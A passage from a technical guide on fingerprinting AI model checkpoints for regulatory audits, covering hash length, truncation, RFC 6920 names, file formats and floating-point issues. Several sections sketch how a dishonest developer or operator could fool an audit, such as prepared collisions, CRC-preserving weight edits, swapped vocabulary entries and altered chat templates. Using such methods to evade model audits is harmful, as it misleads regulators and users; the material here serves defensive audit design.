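Cryptographers measure the difficulty of an attack in bits. If an attack takes 2^N operations, the strength against it is N bits, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. According to Farrell and colleagues, a digest needs x bits to make finding a second preimage take 2^x work, but 2x bits to make finding any collision equally hard.

The difference comes from the number of pairs an attacker can compare. If the digest has n bits, each new file has one chance in 2^n of matching a particular digest, so an attacker looking for a second preimage expects to try about 2^n files. An attacker who only wants two files with the same digest can compare each new file's digest with all the earlier ones. Among k files there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and a match becomes likely once that number is close to 2^n, which happens when k is around 2^(n/2). Similarly,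 in a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, but the chance that somebody shares yours is only about 6%.

Dang sets three requirements for a truncated digest. The hash function's full digest must be longer than the shortened one. The shortened digest must consist of the full digest's leftmost bits. If the application needs collision resistance, the shortened digest must have at least twice as many bits as the required strength. In Dang's example, keeping only the first 96 bits of a SHA-256 digest reduces its collision resistance from 128 bits to 48. Starting from a longer digest, such as SHA-512's, would not help, because the strength depends on how many bits the application keeps.

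Farrell and colleagues also suggest a rough minimum of 100 bits, expecting "very few, if any" applications to get useful security from fewer. They consider 32 bits "essentially useless for security in almost all cases", though possibly useful for naming things. The 100-bit minimum is low if collisions matter, because a hash of that length gives only 50 bits of strength against them.

### Five lengths compared

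The table applies these rules to five hash lengths. The last column gives the expected number of pairs that match by accident in a register of 100,000 different models.

| Digest length | Hexadecimal digits | Tries for a second preimage | Tries for a collision | Accidental matches among 100,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 8 | 2^32 (4.3 billion) | 2^16 (65,536) | 1.2 |
| 40 bits | 10 | 2^40 (1.1 trillion) | 2^20 (1 million) | 0.005 |
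| 64 bits | 16 | 2^64 (1.8 × 10^19) | 2^32 (4.3 billion) | 3 × 10^−10 |
| 128 bits | 32 | 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) | 2^64 (1.8 × 10^19) | 1.5 × 10^−29 |
| 256 bits | 64 | 2^256 (1.2 × 10^77) | 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) | 4 × 10^−68 |

The numbers of tries are order-of-magnitude estimates (the average for a collision is about a quarter higher), and they assume that nobody knows a better method than trying files. The second-preimage figure in the bottom row is too high for very large files, as explained below.

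The last column comes from the same count of pairs. For m models and n bits, the expected number of accidental matches is

m(m − 1) / (2 × 2^n)

A register of 100,000 models contains just under 5 billion pairs. There are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit labels, so its keeper should expect roughly one pair of different models to share a label. Individual users would hardly ever notice, because the chance that any of the other 99,999 models shares one particular model's label is about one in 43,000.

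At 40 bits, the chance of any accidental match in the whole register is about one in 220, and at 64 bits accidental matches are no longer a practical concern. Deliberate matches still are, because finding a collision at 64 bits takes 4.3 billion tries, as many as finding a second preimage for one of the web UI's old eight-digit labels. A hash long enough to tell files apart can therefore be far too short for an audit, and years without a clash in a register don't show that its digests are long enough for one.

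A larger register weakens security if the regulator only checks whether the operator's digest appears somewhere on the list of audited models. An attacker can then match any of the 100,000 entries, which cuts the expected number of tries by a factor of 100,000, a loss of about 17 bits. A second preimage for a 40-bit digest would take about 11 million tries instead of 1.1 trillion. A full SHA-256 digest would still be secure with 17 fewer bits, but the regulator can avoid the loss by comparing the digest only with the entry for the model the operator claims to run.

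### Who had a hand in the audited file

The relevant column of the table depends on who might cheat. Against an operator who must match the digest of a checkpoint that others have fixed, a 128-bit digest provides 128 bits of strength. Against a developer who can adjust two checkpoints before the audit until their digests match, it provides only 64 bits, and the auditor would have to keep the full 256-bit digest to get 128.

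Farrell and colleagues note that many applications need protection only against second preimages. An AI audit will often need protection against collisions too, since the developer is usually the company under examination. Even if the developer is trustworthy, the auditor should ask whether anybody else contributed to the file. If an operator supplied any of its contents before the audit, even a passage of descriptive text, it has had some influence over the target, and the auditor should plan for collisions.

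Dang sets the same requirement for digital signatures, which matters because a regulator may receive the reference digest with the auditor's signature. A signing program signs the digest of a message rather than the message, so if two messages have the same digest, a signature on one is also valid for the other. The signature is therefore only as strong as the weaker of the signing method and the digest's collision resistance. For 112 bits of strength, Dang requires a digest of at least 224 bits. A full SHA-256 digest is long enough, but every truncated length in the table is too short.

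Dang also describes a "malicious message preparer", who drafts a message for somebody else to sign. The preparer finds two messages with the same digest, gets a signature on one, and later claims the signer signed the other. The developer in an audit is in much the same position, because it prepares the checkpoint whose digest the auditor signs.

One defence is randomised hashing, in which the signer mixes a fresh random string into the message before hashing it. The preparer does not know the string in advance, so two messages prepared to have the same hash will almost certainly have different hashes once the string is added. Dang calculates that this could give a signer 112 bits of protection against a malicious preparer even with SHA-1, an older hash function with less than 80 bits of collision resistance. An auditor using this method would have to give the regulator the random string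 along with the digest so that the regulator could repeat the calculation.

The method protects only the signer. An auditor who colluded with the developer could choose the string to suit a prepared pair, leaving the regulator no safer than before. NIST has also decided to withdraw the publication that specifies the method, according to its *Crypto Publication Review Project*, a list of its reviews of cryptographic standards. Keeping all 256 bits of an ordinary SHA-256 digest is simpler and easier to explain to a regulator.

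### Why some NIST rules allow 32 bits

Dang's document also gives much shorter lengths, but these are for message authentication codes, which a sender computes from a message and a secret key shared with the recipient. It permits codes of 32 bits in one setting, calls 64 bits commonly acceptable there, and discourages anything shorter than 64.

The key makes the short lengths tolerable. A forger without the key can test a guess only by submitting it to the recipient, who can count the failures and change the key. With a 32-bit code and a limit of 4,096 failed attempts per key, the forger's chance of success is 2^12 / 2^32 = 2^−20, about one in a million.

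Computing a weight fingerprint requires no secret, so an attacker can test as many candidate files as its computing power allows without the regulator seeing the failures. An audit scheme therefore cannot use the lengths that NIST allows for authentication codes.

### The correction for large checkpoints

For SHA-256, resistance to second preimages weakens slightly as files get longer. NIST expresses the loss as

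L(M) = log2(len(M) / B)

where len(M) is the length of the file in bits and B is the size of the blocks in which the hash function processes it. For SHA-256, B is 512 bits, or 64 bytes, and the strength against second preimages is 256 − L(M) bits. NIST took the correction from a 2005 paper by John Kelsey and Bruce Schneier. For a checkpoint of 140 gigabytes, the calculation is as follows:

len(M) = 140 × 10^9 × 8 = 1.12 × 10^12 bits

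len(M) / B = 1.12 × 10^12 / 512 ≈ 2.19 × 10^9 ≈ 2^31 blocks

L(M) ≈ 31

256 − L(M) ≈ 225 bits

The loss of 31 bits divides the attacker's work by about two billion, but 2^225 operations are still out of reach. The loss grows by only one bit each time the file's size doubles. Dang gives a strength of 232 bits for a one-gigabyte file and 201 bits for the longest input that SHA-256 allows.

A truncated digest has a lower limit of its own. Dang gives its strength against second preimages as the smaller of two numbers, the corrected strength of the full digest and the length of the truncated one. For the 140-gigabyte checkpoint, this gives

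128-bit digest: min(225, 128) = 128 bits

40-bit digest: min(225, 40) = 40 bits

The correction makes no difference to either. It would affect this checkpoint only if the auditor kept more than 225 bits of the digest, and a digest that long would still have ample strength. Shortening the digest to 40 bits reduces its strength far more than the length of the file could.

The correction does not apply to collisions. A full SHA-256 digest has 128 bits of collision resistance whatever the size of the checkpoint, so the relevant figure for an audit that has to guard against the developer is 128 bits rather than 225. An auditor who still wants to avoid the loss can use SHA-512/256, another approved function, which also produces a 256-bit digest but keeps 256 bits of strength against second preimages for files of any permitted length.

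Being slow to hash does not protect a very large file, either. Dang counts the work of finding a second preimage in steps of the hash function, each of which processes one block, rather than in hashes of whole files. A try against a 140-gigabyte checkpoint may therefore take less work than reading all 140 gigabytes.

### The standing of the rules

NIST decided in December 2022 to withdraw SP 800-107, so an audit scheme that cites it will soon need to cite something else. According to the planning note on the document's page, NIST has moved the supplementary material to its web page on hash functions, which has the current strength table and the formula for L(M). The programme that validates cryptographic products is to issue new guidance containing the requirements that no other standard covers, and NIST will complete the withdrawal once that guidance is out. NIST's list of reviews still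 included this condition when it was updated in May 2026.

In its *Decision to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard*, NIST promises to add any guidance from SP 800-107 that belongs in that standard, which defines SHA-256. NIST plans to publish the revised version, FIPS 180-5, before the end of 2030. The web page gives the strengths of the approved functions but does not repeat the rules for truncating their digests. The arithmetic behind the truncation rule will still hold after NIST retires SP 800-107, but an auditor would do well to write the rule into the audit scheme rather than rely on a reference to that document.

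For systems important to national security, the US National Security Agency (NSA) requires longer digests than any discussed so far. Its *CSI CNSA 2.0 FAQ* requires SHA-384 or SHA-512 at all classification levels. By NIST's table, these have 192 and 256 bits of collision resistance. In a March conference presentation, Stern (2026) listed the same two functions and expected no major revisions to the NSA's list during the move to quantum-resistant cryptography.

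All these strengths assume that attackers have no shortcut. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI cast doubt on that assumption in other areas of cryptography by announcing weaknesses their researchers had found. They said these do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin infers from the NSA's advice to users that some elliptic curves are no longer strong enough, while others remain acceptable, as does the older RSA method with keys of at least 3,072 bits. Many digital signatures are based on elliptic curves or RSA, so if Bellovin is right, an auditor has more immediate reason to check how it signs its reference digests than how it computes them.

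NIST (2026) responded that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but that advances in AI made it urgent for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections. An audit record may have to last for years. If its hash function becomes weak in that time, the auditor will need the checkpoint itself, not just the old digest, to compute a new digest with a stronger function.

### Names that include the length

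Truncation can also cause misunderstandings, as the web UI's users found when one file had both an eight-digit and a ten-digit label. Dang warns that attackers can exploit confusion about which hash function the parties used or how many bits they kept, and says the application is responsible for making sure all parties know both.

RFC 6920 deals with this by defining a "named information" identifier, which consists of the hash function, the length if the digest is truncated, and the value. A full SHA-256 digest has the label sha-256, and one cut to its first 32 bits has sha-256-32. Farrell and colleagues registered six lengths for SHA-256: 256, 128, 120, 96, 64 and 32 bits. The 120-bit length exists because the compact form of a name begins with an 8-bit header, which brings the total to 128 bits, a convenient size for many protocols.

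The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the register, *Named Information*. In the version updated in October 2025, all six lengths have the status "current". Farrell and colleagues explain that a current entry may still be unsuitable for a particular purpose, so the status is not a recommendation. IANA has added other functions to the register, including SHA-512 and the SHA-3 family, but no other truncated forms of SHA-256. The web UI's ten-digit label therefore has no registered name, and neither does BLAKE3, one of the functions that Civitai uses.

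Under the RFC, two names are the same only if the function, the length and the value all match. Farrell and colleagues warn in particular against treating a 32-bit name as equal to the full name that begins with the same bits. Many different objects share any given 32-bit name. If a publisher identifies a file by its full digest but a program accepts the first 32 bits as equivalent, the file has only 32 bits of protection in that program.

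While the standard was in draft, James Manger of Telstra wanted to leave the length out of the label. Farrell (2012), in *Indicating hash size in 'ni' URIs*, a message to an IETF mailing list, replied that this would make mistakes more likely. A careless programmer might compare two names only up to the end of the shorter one, and so accept the short name as a match for the full one. Including the length in the label prevents this because the names then differ right after "sha-256", where the short name continues with a hyphen and the full name with a semicolon.

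The same mistake could occur in an audit. Suppose the regulator's program accepts a digest from the operator and compares only as many digits as it receives. If the operator sends ten digits, the program will check only 40 bits and report a match without indicating that it skipped the other 54 digits. The program should require the length that the auditor recorded and reject anything shorter.

As another remedy, Manger suggested feeding the desired length into the hash function along with the content, so that the short digest would no longer be the beginning of the long one. Farrell objected that people who already had SHA-256 digests for a large collection would have to hash everything again to turn them into names. With simple truncation, a register of full digests can supply shorter ones on request. No one can recover the full digest from a shortened one, so the register should store the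 full digest even if people mostly use the short one.

The RFC defines the input to the hash function only for public keys and leaves other cases to other specifications. By default, the input is the bytes a user would receive on requesting the object. That is clear enough for a picture or a document, but a model may consist of several files, and two programs may write the same weights as different bytes. A name such as sha-256-128 specifies the hash function and the hash length, but not which bytes the auditor hashed.

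### Reading a fingerprint aloud

The ordinary form of an RFC 6920 name mixes capital and small letters, which is awkward on the telephone. Farrell and colleagues therefore define a second form for people to speak, using only the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. The speaker may break the value up with hyphens, and a check digit can follow it to catch slips. Their example is a public key whose digest they cut to 120 bits:

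nih:sha-256-120;5326-9057-e12f-e2b7-4ba0-7c89-2560-a2;f

The final f is the check digit. The letters "nih" stand for "named information for humans".

The check digit comes from a version of Luhn's method for numbers in base 16. The RFC's shorter example, the first 32 bits of the same digest, shows how it works:

1. Write out the digits, 5 3 2 6 9 0 5 7.
2. Working from the right, double every second digit, starting with the last. The 7 becomes 14, the 0 stays 0, the 6 becomes 12 and the 3 becomes 6. (If a doubled value reaches 16 or more, write it in hexadecimal and add its two digits together.)
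3. Add the results to the digits left alone: 14 + 0 + 12 + 6 + 5 + 9 + 2 + 5 = 53.
4. Find what is missing to the next multiple of 16: 64 − 53 = 11, which is b in hexadecimal.

The full spoken name is therefore nih:sha-256-32;53269057;b. The check digit catches any single wrong digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits, except a 0 with an f. It does not protect against an attacker, who can calculate the right check digit for a false fingerprint. It also does not lengthen the digest.

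In the RFC's example, Alice runs a server and Bob wants to be sure that he is connecting to it. Alice telephones Bob and reads out the short name of the server's public key. Bob types the name into his program, which stores it and later compares it with the key that the server presents. An auditor could give a regulator a reference digest in the same way, with the telephone call as the trusted channel. Farrell and colleagues point out that a match can be trusted only as far as the name itself. The regulator therefore has to be confident that the caller is the auditor.

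A 120-bit fingerprint has 30 hexadecimal digits, compared with 64 for the full digest. It gives 120 bits of strength if the developer is honest and the danger comes from the operator or the download. It gives only 60 bits against a developer who could have prepared two checkpoints with the same fingerprint, so in that case the auditor should read out all 64 digits or send the full digest by another trusted route.

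People who compare two long fingerprints on a screen may look only at the ends. Someone who checks the first four and last four digits compares only 32 bits, however long the fingerprints are, and an attacker who knows this habit needs to match only those eight digits. Bob avoids this problem because he types in the whole fingerprint once and his program makes every later comparison.

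## Same weights, different bytes: TensorFlow, safetensors and GGUF files

An RFC 6920 name does not specify which bytes to hash. How much this matters for a model depends on the rules programs follow when writing its weights to a file.

### Deterministic and canonical encoding

An encoding is a rule for turning weights into bytes. It is deterministic if a given program always turns the same weights into the same bytes. It is canonical if it allows exactly one byte string for each set of weights, whichever program writes it.

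Brömme (2026), in *Algorithmically Presented Numbers and Canonical Representations in Cryptographic Protocols*, uses fractions to explain the difference between deterministic output and a canonical format. A program that always writes one half as "1/2" is deterministic. But if the program that reads the result also accepts "2/4", the format is not canonical, because another program could write the same number as "2/4", which has an unrelated digest.

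In symbols, let enc(x) be the string that the encoder writes for x, and let dec be the decoder that reads it. Any usable encoding must return what went in:

dec(enc(x)) = x

A canonical encoding must also satisfy

dec⁻¹({x}) = {enc(x)}

where the left side is the set of all strings that the decoder reads as x. The set may have only one member. In the example it has two, "1/2" and "2/4".

Canonical rules must be detailed. For fractions, Brömme requires lowest terms, a positive denominator, ASCII characters, exactly one slash, no spaces, no plus sign and no leading zeros. If the rules omitted any of these, two careful programmers could write the same fraction differently.

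An audit does not always need a canonical encoding. If the operator keeps the audited file exactly as it arrived, the digest will match regardless of how the developer's program wrote it. But if somebody loads the weights and saves them again, the new file may have different bytes, and therefore a different digest, even though the weights are the same.

### Why Protocol Buffers output is not canonical

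TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, stores models using Protocol Buffers, Google's system for writing structured data as bytes. Programmers often want to hash these bytes to check whether two messages are the same. Protocol Buffers' *Proto Serialization Is Not Canonical* advises against relying on this, because even deterministic output can change when somebody updates the library, changes the application, builds it with different settings or edits the schema (the list of fields a message may contain). It describes hashes of the output as "fragile and not stable across time or space".

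The main obstacle is unknown fields. When an old program receives a message from a newer one, the message may contain fields that the old program's schema does not list. The program keeps these fields so that no data is lost when it passes the message on, but it cannot put them into a standard form. It would have to standardize the contents of a nested message and leave a plain string of bytes unchanged, but the byte format marks both in the same way. Most implementations also write unknown fields after the known ones, so the order of the fields depends on which ones are in the program's schema.

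Some of the instability is deliberate. Google's developers leave the order of fields undefined so that they can make later versions faster or smaller. They also want some configurations to scramble the order so that nobody depends on it.

The Protocol Buffers documentation recommends that people who need a fingerprint write a separate function for each type of message and name every field in it. A general-purpose function can work for years and then go wrong, with no change to its code, when a message first contains an unknown field. In an audit, a mismatch after a long run of matches would look like tampering. Whoever writes the function by hand still has to decide how to handle some awkward cases, such as badly encoded text and negative zero.

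### TensorFlow's SavedModel fingerprint

TensorFlow saves a model as a folder called a SavedModel. A Protocol Buffers file, saved_model.pb, describes the computation. The weights are in a subfolder, which TensorFlow's *SavedModel* guide describes as containing one or more data files and an index.

Users had asked for a fingerprint to trace where models came from and count how many were in use. *SavedModel Fingerprinting* (Song, 2022), the accepted design for this feature, gives the example of two programs saving the same model, a single variable with the value 1.0. The two copies of saved_model.pb differ because TensorFlow adds a running number to function and variable names, and because Protocol Buffers does not guarantee the order of the functions. Even saving a model twice in a row from one program produces two different files.

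Song's solution was to provide several hashes and let users choose. The fields in TensorFlow's *tf.saved_model.experimental.Fingerprint* are as follows:

| Field | What it covers |
|---|---|
| saved_model_checksum | The bytes of saved_model.pb, exactly as stored |
| graph_def_program_hash | The graph of the computation, with its library of functions |
| signature_def_hash | The signatures, which tell a C++ serving program what to load |
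| saved_object_graph_hash | The object structure, useful when a Python program loads the model |
| checkpoint_hash | The checkpoint, which contains the weights |
| version | A version number, not a hash |

Each hash is a 64-bit number. TensorFlow describes saved_model_checksum as non-deterministic because unimportant changes alter it. Song calls the next three fields program hashes. Before computing them, TensorFlow standardises the model's description, such as by removing serial numbers from the names. Two models with the same three program hashes should perform the same computation even if their files differ.

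Models with matching program hashes can have different weights. A fine-tuned copy normally performs the same sequence of operations as the original, so all three program hashes would probably match. An auditor could detect the retraining only by comparing checkpoint_hash.

TensorFlow also offers a "singleprint", which leaves out saved_model_checksum and joins the other four hashes with slashes. It contains 256 bits, as many as a SHA-256 digest, but is much weaker for an audit. Only one of the four hashes depends on the weights, so an attacker who changes only the weights has to match just 64 bits, which is too few to guard against a dishonest developer.

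The attack may be easier still if the SavedModel fingerprint uses FarmHash, as TensorFlow's general-purpose fingerprint code does. FarmHash was built for speed rather than for resisting attackers, so an attacker may have quicker methods than trying one file after another. Song chose 64 bits because the consequences of a collision were "not so terrible" for the intended uses, which is a reasonable judgement for counting models.

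It is also unclear how much of the weights checkpoint_hash covers. Song describes it as a hash of the "checkpoint file", but a SavedModel's checkpoint consists of several files. If the hash covers the data files, any change to a weight should alter it. If it covers only the index, the weights affect it only through what the index records about each tensor, which is its number type, shape, position and a 32-bit checksum called CRC32C (TensorFlow's *BundleEntryProtoOrBuilder*). Like the CRC32 values that Civitai records, this checksum does not protect against an attacker. An operator could alter some weights, then use simple algebra to adjust the last bits of a few dozen others so that the checksum, and therefore the index and its hash, stayed the same. checkpoint_hash is therefore not reliable proof that the weights are unchanged. An auditor can avoid the question by computing SHA-256 digests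 of the data files directly.

TensorFlow stores the fingerprint in the same folder as the model, in a file called fingerprint.pb. Anyone who can replace the model there can replace the fingerprint too, as the Linux Mint intruder did with the checksum. Song planned for TensorFlow to log a warning rather than refuse the model if the fingerprint did not match saved_model.pb. The design lists security concerns among the questions still to investigate.

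### Safetensors: a new label, a new digest

Many developers share weights in safetensors files, a simpler format from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header follows in JSON, a common text format for labelled data, and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions. The tensors' bytes make up the rest of the file.

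Hugging Face also allows spaces at the end of the header and an optional header entry called `__metadata__`, which can contain any text labels. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows an example from the file for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, where the metadata is just `"format": "pt"`. The "pt" stands for PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

Because of these options, many different files can contain the same tensors. Take a file with one tensor, named w, which holds the single 32-bit number 1.0. Give it the same metadata as GPT-2. Without unnecessary spaces the header has 85 characters, and three spaces at the end bring it to 88. Then make a copy in which the only change is the label, from pt to tf:

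| Part of the file | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Header length, 8 bytes | 58 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 | 58 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 |
| Header, 88 bytes | includes `"format":"pt"` | includes `"format":"tf"` |
| Tensor w, 4 bytes | 00 00 80 3F | 00 00 80 3F |

(58 is the hexadecimal form of 88, and the format puts the lowest byte of each number first.)

The files differ in two of their 100 bytes, so their SHA-256 digests are unrelated. If the auditor hashes only the last four bytes, the digests are the same. Deleting the spaces in the header and correcting the header length produces a 97-byte file with the same tensor and metadata but a third full-file digest.

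### GGUF: hashing the tensors without the metadata

llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, uses a format called GGUF, which keeps the tensors and a large amount of metadata in one file. A publisher may correct the metadata long after releasing a model, and each correction changes the digest of the file. The developers wrote a tool, described in llama.cpp's *gguf-hash*, for people who want to know whether the tensors are still the same.

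The tool goes through the tensors in the order in which the file lists them. It hashes the raw bytes of each tensor and prints the digest beside the tensor's name. It also feeds the same bytes into a running hash for the whole model. If the tensors' bytes are t1 to tn, the whole-model digest is

H(t1 ‖ t2 ‖ … ‖ tn)

For a file with ten tensors, the user gets eleven digests of each type. If the whole-model digest doesn't match the reference, the other ten show which tensors have changed. A regulator could then see that an operator had altered only one layer.

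By default the tool uses xxh64, a fast 64-bit hash that the developers chose for automated tests. They recommend SHA-256 to users who want assurance that a model is intact, but users have to select it. When the tool checks a file against a saved list of hashes, it uses the strongest type in the list. If an auditor made the list with the default settings, the tool would check the file with xxh64.

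File names can also cause a false alarm. The tool looks up each digest by file name as well as tensor name (llama.cpp, *gguf-hash.cpp*). If the regulator saves the model under a new name, the tool finds no matching entries and reports them as missing from the list rather than as mismatches.

A more serious weakness is that the tool hashes only the raw bytes. If an operator swaps the names of two tensors of the same size in the file, the model will use each in place of the other and probably produce nonsense, yet the whole-model digest stays the same because the bytes and their order have not changed. The separate digests expose the swap, since each name now appears beside the other tensor's digest. An auditor who uses gguf-hash should therefore keep the full list of digests.

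Changing the order has the opposite effect. If a program writes the same tensors in a different order, the whole-model digest changes although the model is the same. A script in *GGUF Tools*, a collection of small programs on GitHub, avoids this by sorting the fields before it hashes them. It produces five SHA-256 digests:

- one for the general metadata
- one for the tensor metadata, which presumably includes the tensors' names and shapes
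- one for all the metadata together
- one for the tensor data
- one for everything

If the overall digest changes but the digest of the tensor data does not, the weights are the same and the regulator needs to inspect only the metadata.

Sorting brings the encoding closer to canonical, but only for people who use the same script or copy its rules exactly. The overall digest does not match the output of ordinary hashing programs. The collection's description calls its scripts "experimental and likely not very well tested", so an auditor would want to check the code before relying on it.

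### What a weights-only digest misses

Ignoring the metadata prevents false alarms when someone corrects a description, but some metadata affects what the model does. A language model works with numbers, so a tokenizer splits the user's text into pieces and looks up each piece's number in a vocabulary. The same vocabulary turns the model's output back into text.

In a GGUF file, the vocabulary is part of the metadata. Another script in *GGUF Tools* joins the metadata from one file to the tensors from another. The new file would have the same gguf-hash digests as the file that supplied the tensors, even if its vocabulary came from a different model. An operator could also swap only the vocabulary entries for "yes" and "no". The audited weights could then compute the same answer to a question as before, but the user would read the opposite.

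The configuration also matters, including settings such as the number of layers and how the model tracks word order. Chat models also come with a template that adds text around each user message, and an operator could add instructions to it that the auditor never saw.

Developers usually store a safetensors model's tokenizer and configuration in separate files, so a digest of the entire weight file does not cover them. The auditor also needs a digest of each of these files, which a manifest can provide.

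If the auditor can keep only one kind of digest, a hash of the whole file is safer. It occasionally raises a false alarm over a harmless label, which somebody can resolve by comparing the two headers, but a weights-only digest can lead the regulator to accept a model that behaves differently from the audited one. Keeping both is better still, because when only one matches, the regulator can go straight to the metadata, most of which people can read.

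### The same number in different formats

Changing the number format affects the tensor bytes themselves. Developers often train a model in one format and distribute it in another to save memory. Three common formats are float32, which has 32 bits, and bfloat16 and float16, which have 16 each. All three store a number as a sign, an exponent (a power of two) and a fraction, but they divide their bits differently:

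| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | 1.0 | 0.1, rounded | Zero | Minus zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3F800000 | 3DCCCCCD | 00000000 | 80000000 |
| bfloat16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3F80 | 3DCD | 0000 | 8000 |
| float16 | 1, 5, 10 | 3C00 | 2E66 | 0000 | 8000 |

The number 1.0 is 2^0 with no fraction. The formats add a fixed amount to the exponent before storing it, 127 in float32 and bfloat16 and 15 in float16. In binary, the results are:

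float32: 0 01111111 00000000000000000000000 = 3F800000

bfloat16: 0 01111111 0000000 = 3F80

float16: 0 01111 0000000000 = 3C00

Each of these number formats stores 1.0 exactly, but each uses different bytes. Every ordinary bfloat16 number also has an exact float32 equivalent, so an operator can convert a whole checkpoint from bfloat16 to float32 without changing any weight's value. The file doubles in size and its digest changes.

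Converting weights from float32 to bfloat16 usually loses information. For example, 0.1 is stored as 3DCCCCCD in float32 and rounds to 3DCD, or about 0.1001, in bfloat16. Converting it back gives 3DCD0000. An operator who has kept only the bfloat16 copy therefore cannot reconstruct the audited float32 file to prove where the copy came from.

The digest should cover the name of the number format as well as the bytes. The bytes 3C00 mean 1.0 in float16 but 1/128 in bfloat16. gguf-hash does not hash the number type, so relabelling a float16 tensor as bfloat16 would change the weights the program reads without changing any digest, including that tensor's own.

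Floating-point formats have both a zero and a minus zero, which programs treat as equal although their stored bytes differ in the sign bit. Two checkpoints could therefore pass a number-by-number comparison and have different digests. The reverse can happen with NaN ("not a number"), a special value that marks an invalid result. Programs treat NaN as unequal even to itself, so a checkpoint containing one would fail a number-by-number comparison with an exact copy, although the digests would match.

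The Protocol Buffers documentation lists minus zero and NaN among the cases where canonical encoding has no obvious general answer. An encoding could turn every minus zero into zero before hashing, but the two are not completely interchangeable, since 1 divided by zero is plus infinity and 1 divided by minus zero is minus infinity. For an audit, it is simpler to hash the stored bits and treat a file with rewritten zeros as a new file.

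### Quantised models

Quantisation changes the weights more than a switch between these formats usually does. In a simple 8-bit method, the program takes a small group of weights, finds the largest in absolute size, and divides it by 127 to get a scale. It then stores each weight as a whole number of scale steps. For the three weights 0.50, −0.21 and 0.10:

scale = 0.50 / 127 ≈ 0.003937

stored numbers: 127, −53, 25

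weights when read back: 0.500, −0.209, 0.098

Many slightly different groups of weights would produce the same stored numbers, so nobody can recover the original weights or their digest from the quantised file. The quantised model is also a slightly different model, so the auditor's test results do not automatically apply to it.

A converted or quantised model therefore needs its own reference digest and a record of the conversion. The record needs to include the source file's digest, the program's name, version and full settings, and the digest of the result. Anyone who holds the source can then repeat the conversion and compare digests, provided the program rounds the same way on both machines. Without such a record, the regulator has two unrelated digests and only the operator's word that one model came from the other.

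The auditor itself could also convert the tested checkpoint into the formats that operators are likely to use, rerun at least some of the tests on each version, and record all the digests. This takes more work at the audit, but it would let the data trust proposed by Chan and colleagues accept honest quantisation without taking the operator's word for it.

### Different labels, identical weights: the Pythia-2.8B files

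Hashing can also reveal that files which should differ are the same. This happened in 2026 with Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI publishes for scientific study. Pythia comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and each size has two versions. The standard model was trained on a dataset called the Pile, and the "deduped" model was trained on the Pile with duplicate texts removed. According to EleutherAI's *pythia-6.9b* model page, each model comes with 154 checkpoints saved at different points in its training.

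In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied how early in training a model's internal state reveals certain information, and whether researchers can use it to steer the model's answers. The study used six sizes of Pythia at eight checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Before using any file, Xun hashed its weights and required every checkpoint of a model to have a different digest, since training changes the weights.

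Checkpoints of the standard Pythia-2.8B model with different step numbers contained identical weights. Xun discovered this before collecting results and switched to a working version. Otherwise the study would have compared a model with itself and could have concluded that nothing changed during training. The files loaded normally and had the expected size, so, as Xun points out, neither check would have revealed the problem.

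Xun hashed the weights rather than the whole files, which works better for finding duplicates. If each file's metadata had included a different step number, the whole-file hashes would all have differed and the duplicates would have gone unnoticed.

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (W. Li, February 2026) traces the history of the files. EleutherAI had uploaded five generations of the model. The first two had no noticeable faults and had identical weights, although the name changed from 2.7b to 2.8b. In the third, every checkpoint of both the standard and the deduped model was a copy of the final checkpoint from the earlier generations. In the fourth, the deduped model was sound, but all the standard checkpoints were the same.

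The fifth generation, named simply pythia-2.8b, had two faults. Each standard checkpoint was available both as a single file and as a set of smaller files. The single files repeated the fourth generation's fault. The smaller files did change from step to step, but they were copies of the deduped model's files for the same steps. A label such as step 1,000 of the standard model therefore referred to two different sets of weights, both wrong, and researchers got one or the other depending on which files their program loaded.

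Checking that all of one model's digests differ would not catch the second fault, because the copied files do differ from one another. To find it, one must compare the standard model's digests with those of the deduped model. Similarly, the keeper of a register of audited models should look for repeated digests across the whole register, not only among the versions of one model.

Digests could not reveal another of Li's findings, that the repeated standard checkpoint in the fourth generation was almost, but not exactly, the same as the final deduped checkpoint. Li noticed the resemblance by treating each model's weights as one long list of numbers and computing cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Identical lists score 1. These two checkpoints scored above 0.99, while the standard and deduped models of the second generation scored about 0.45.

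Li tested whether EleutherAI had trained the 2.8B deduped model on the wrong version of the Pile, and found "convincing but not conclusive" evidence that it had. A digest could not have settled this, because it identifies the weights, not the training data.

EleutherAI was correcting the faulty files when Li wrote. After a correction, the same model name and step number refer to different weights, so a study that recorded only those details leaves readers unsure which weights it used. Xun had tied each model to a particular revision of its files, which avoids this problem as long as that revision remains available. A published digest would let readers check any copy of the files.

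## Recomputed weights and outputs: where floating-point arithmetic breaks exact matching

A checkpoint file has the same SHA-256 digest on every computer. Its stored weights are fixed bits, and SHA-256 processes them with exact operations that involve no rounding. People sometimes doubt this because one network can give slightly different results on two machines, or even twice on the same machine. Hashing a checkpoint does not involve running the network, so those differences do not affect the digest.

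Recomputing weights or outputs can produce different bits even when all parties are honest, and their digests then don't match. An auditor might run into this when repeating a training run to check whether it produces the delivered weights, or when putting a question to the audited model and comparing the answer with the one from the operator's service.

### Why the order of additions matters

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits. A float32 number has 24 binary ones, so between about 67 million and 134 million it can represent only every eighth whole number. The computer rounds everything in between. As a result, the same three numbers can have two different sums:

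(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

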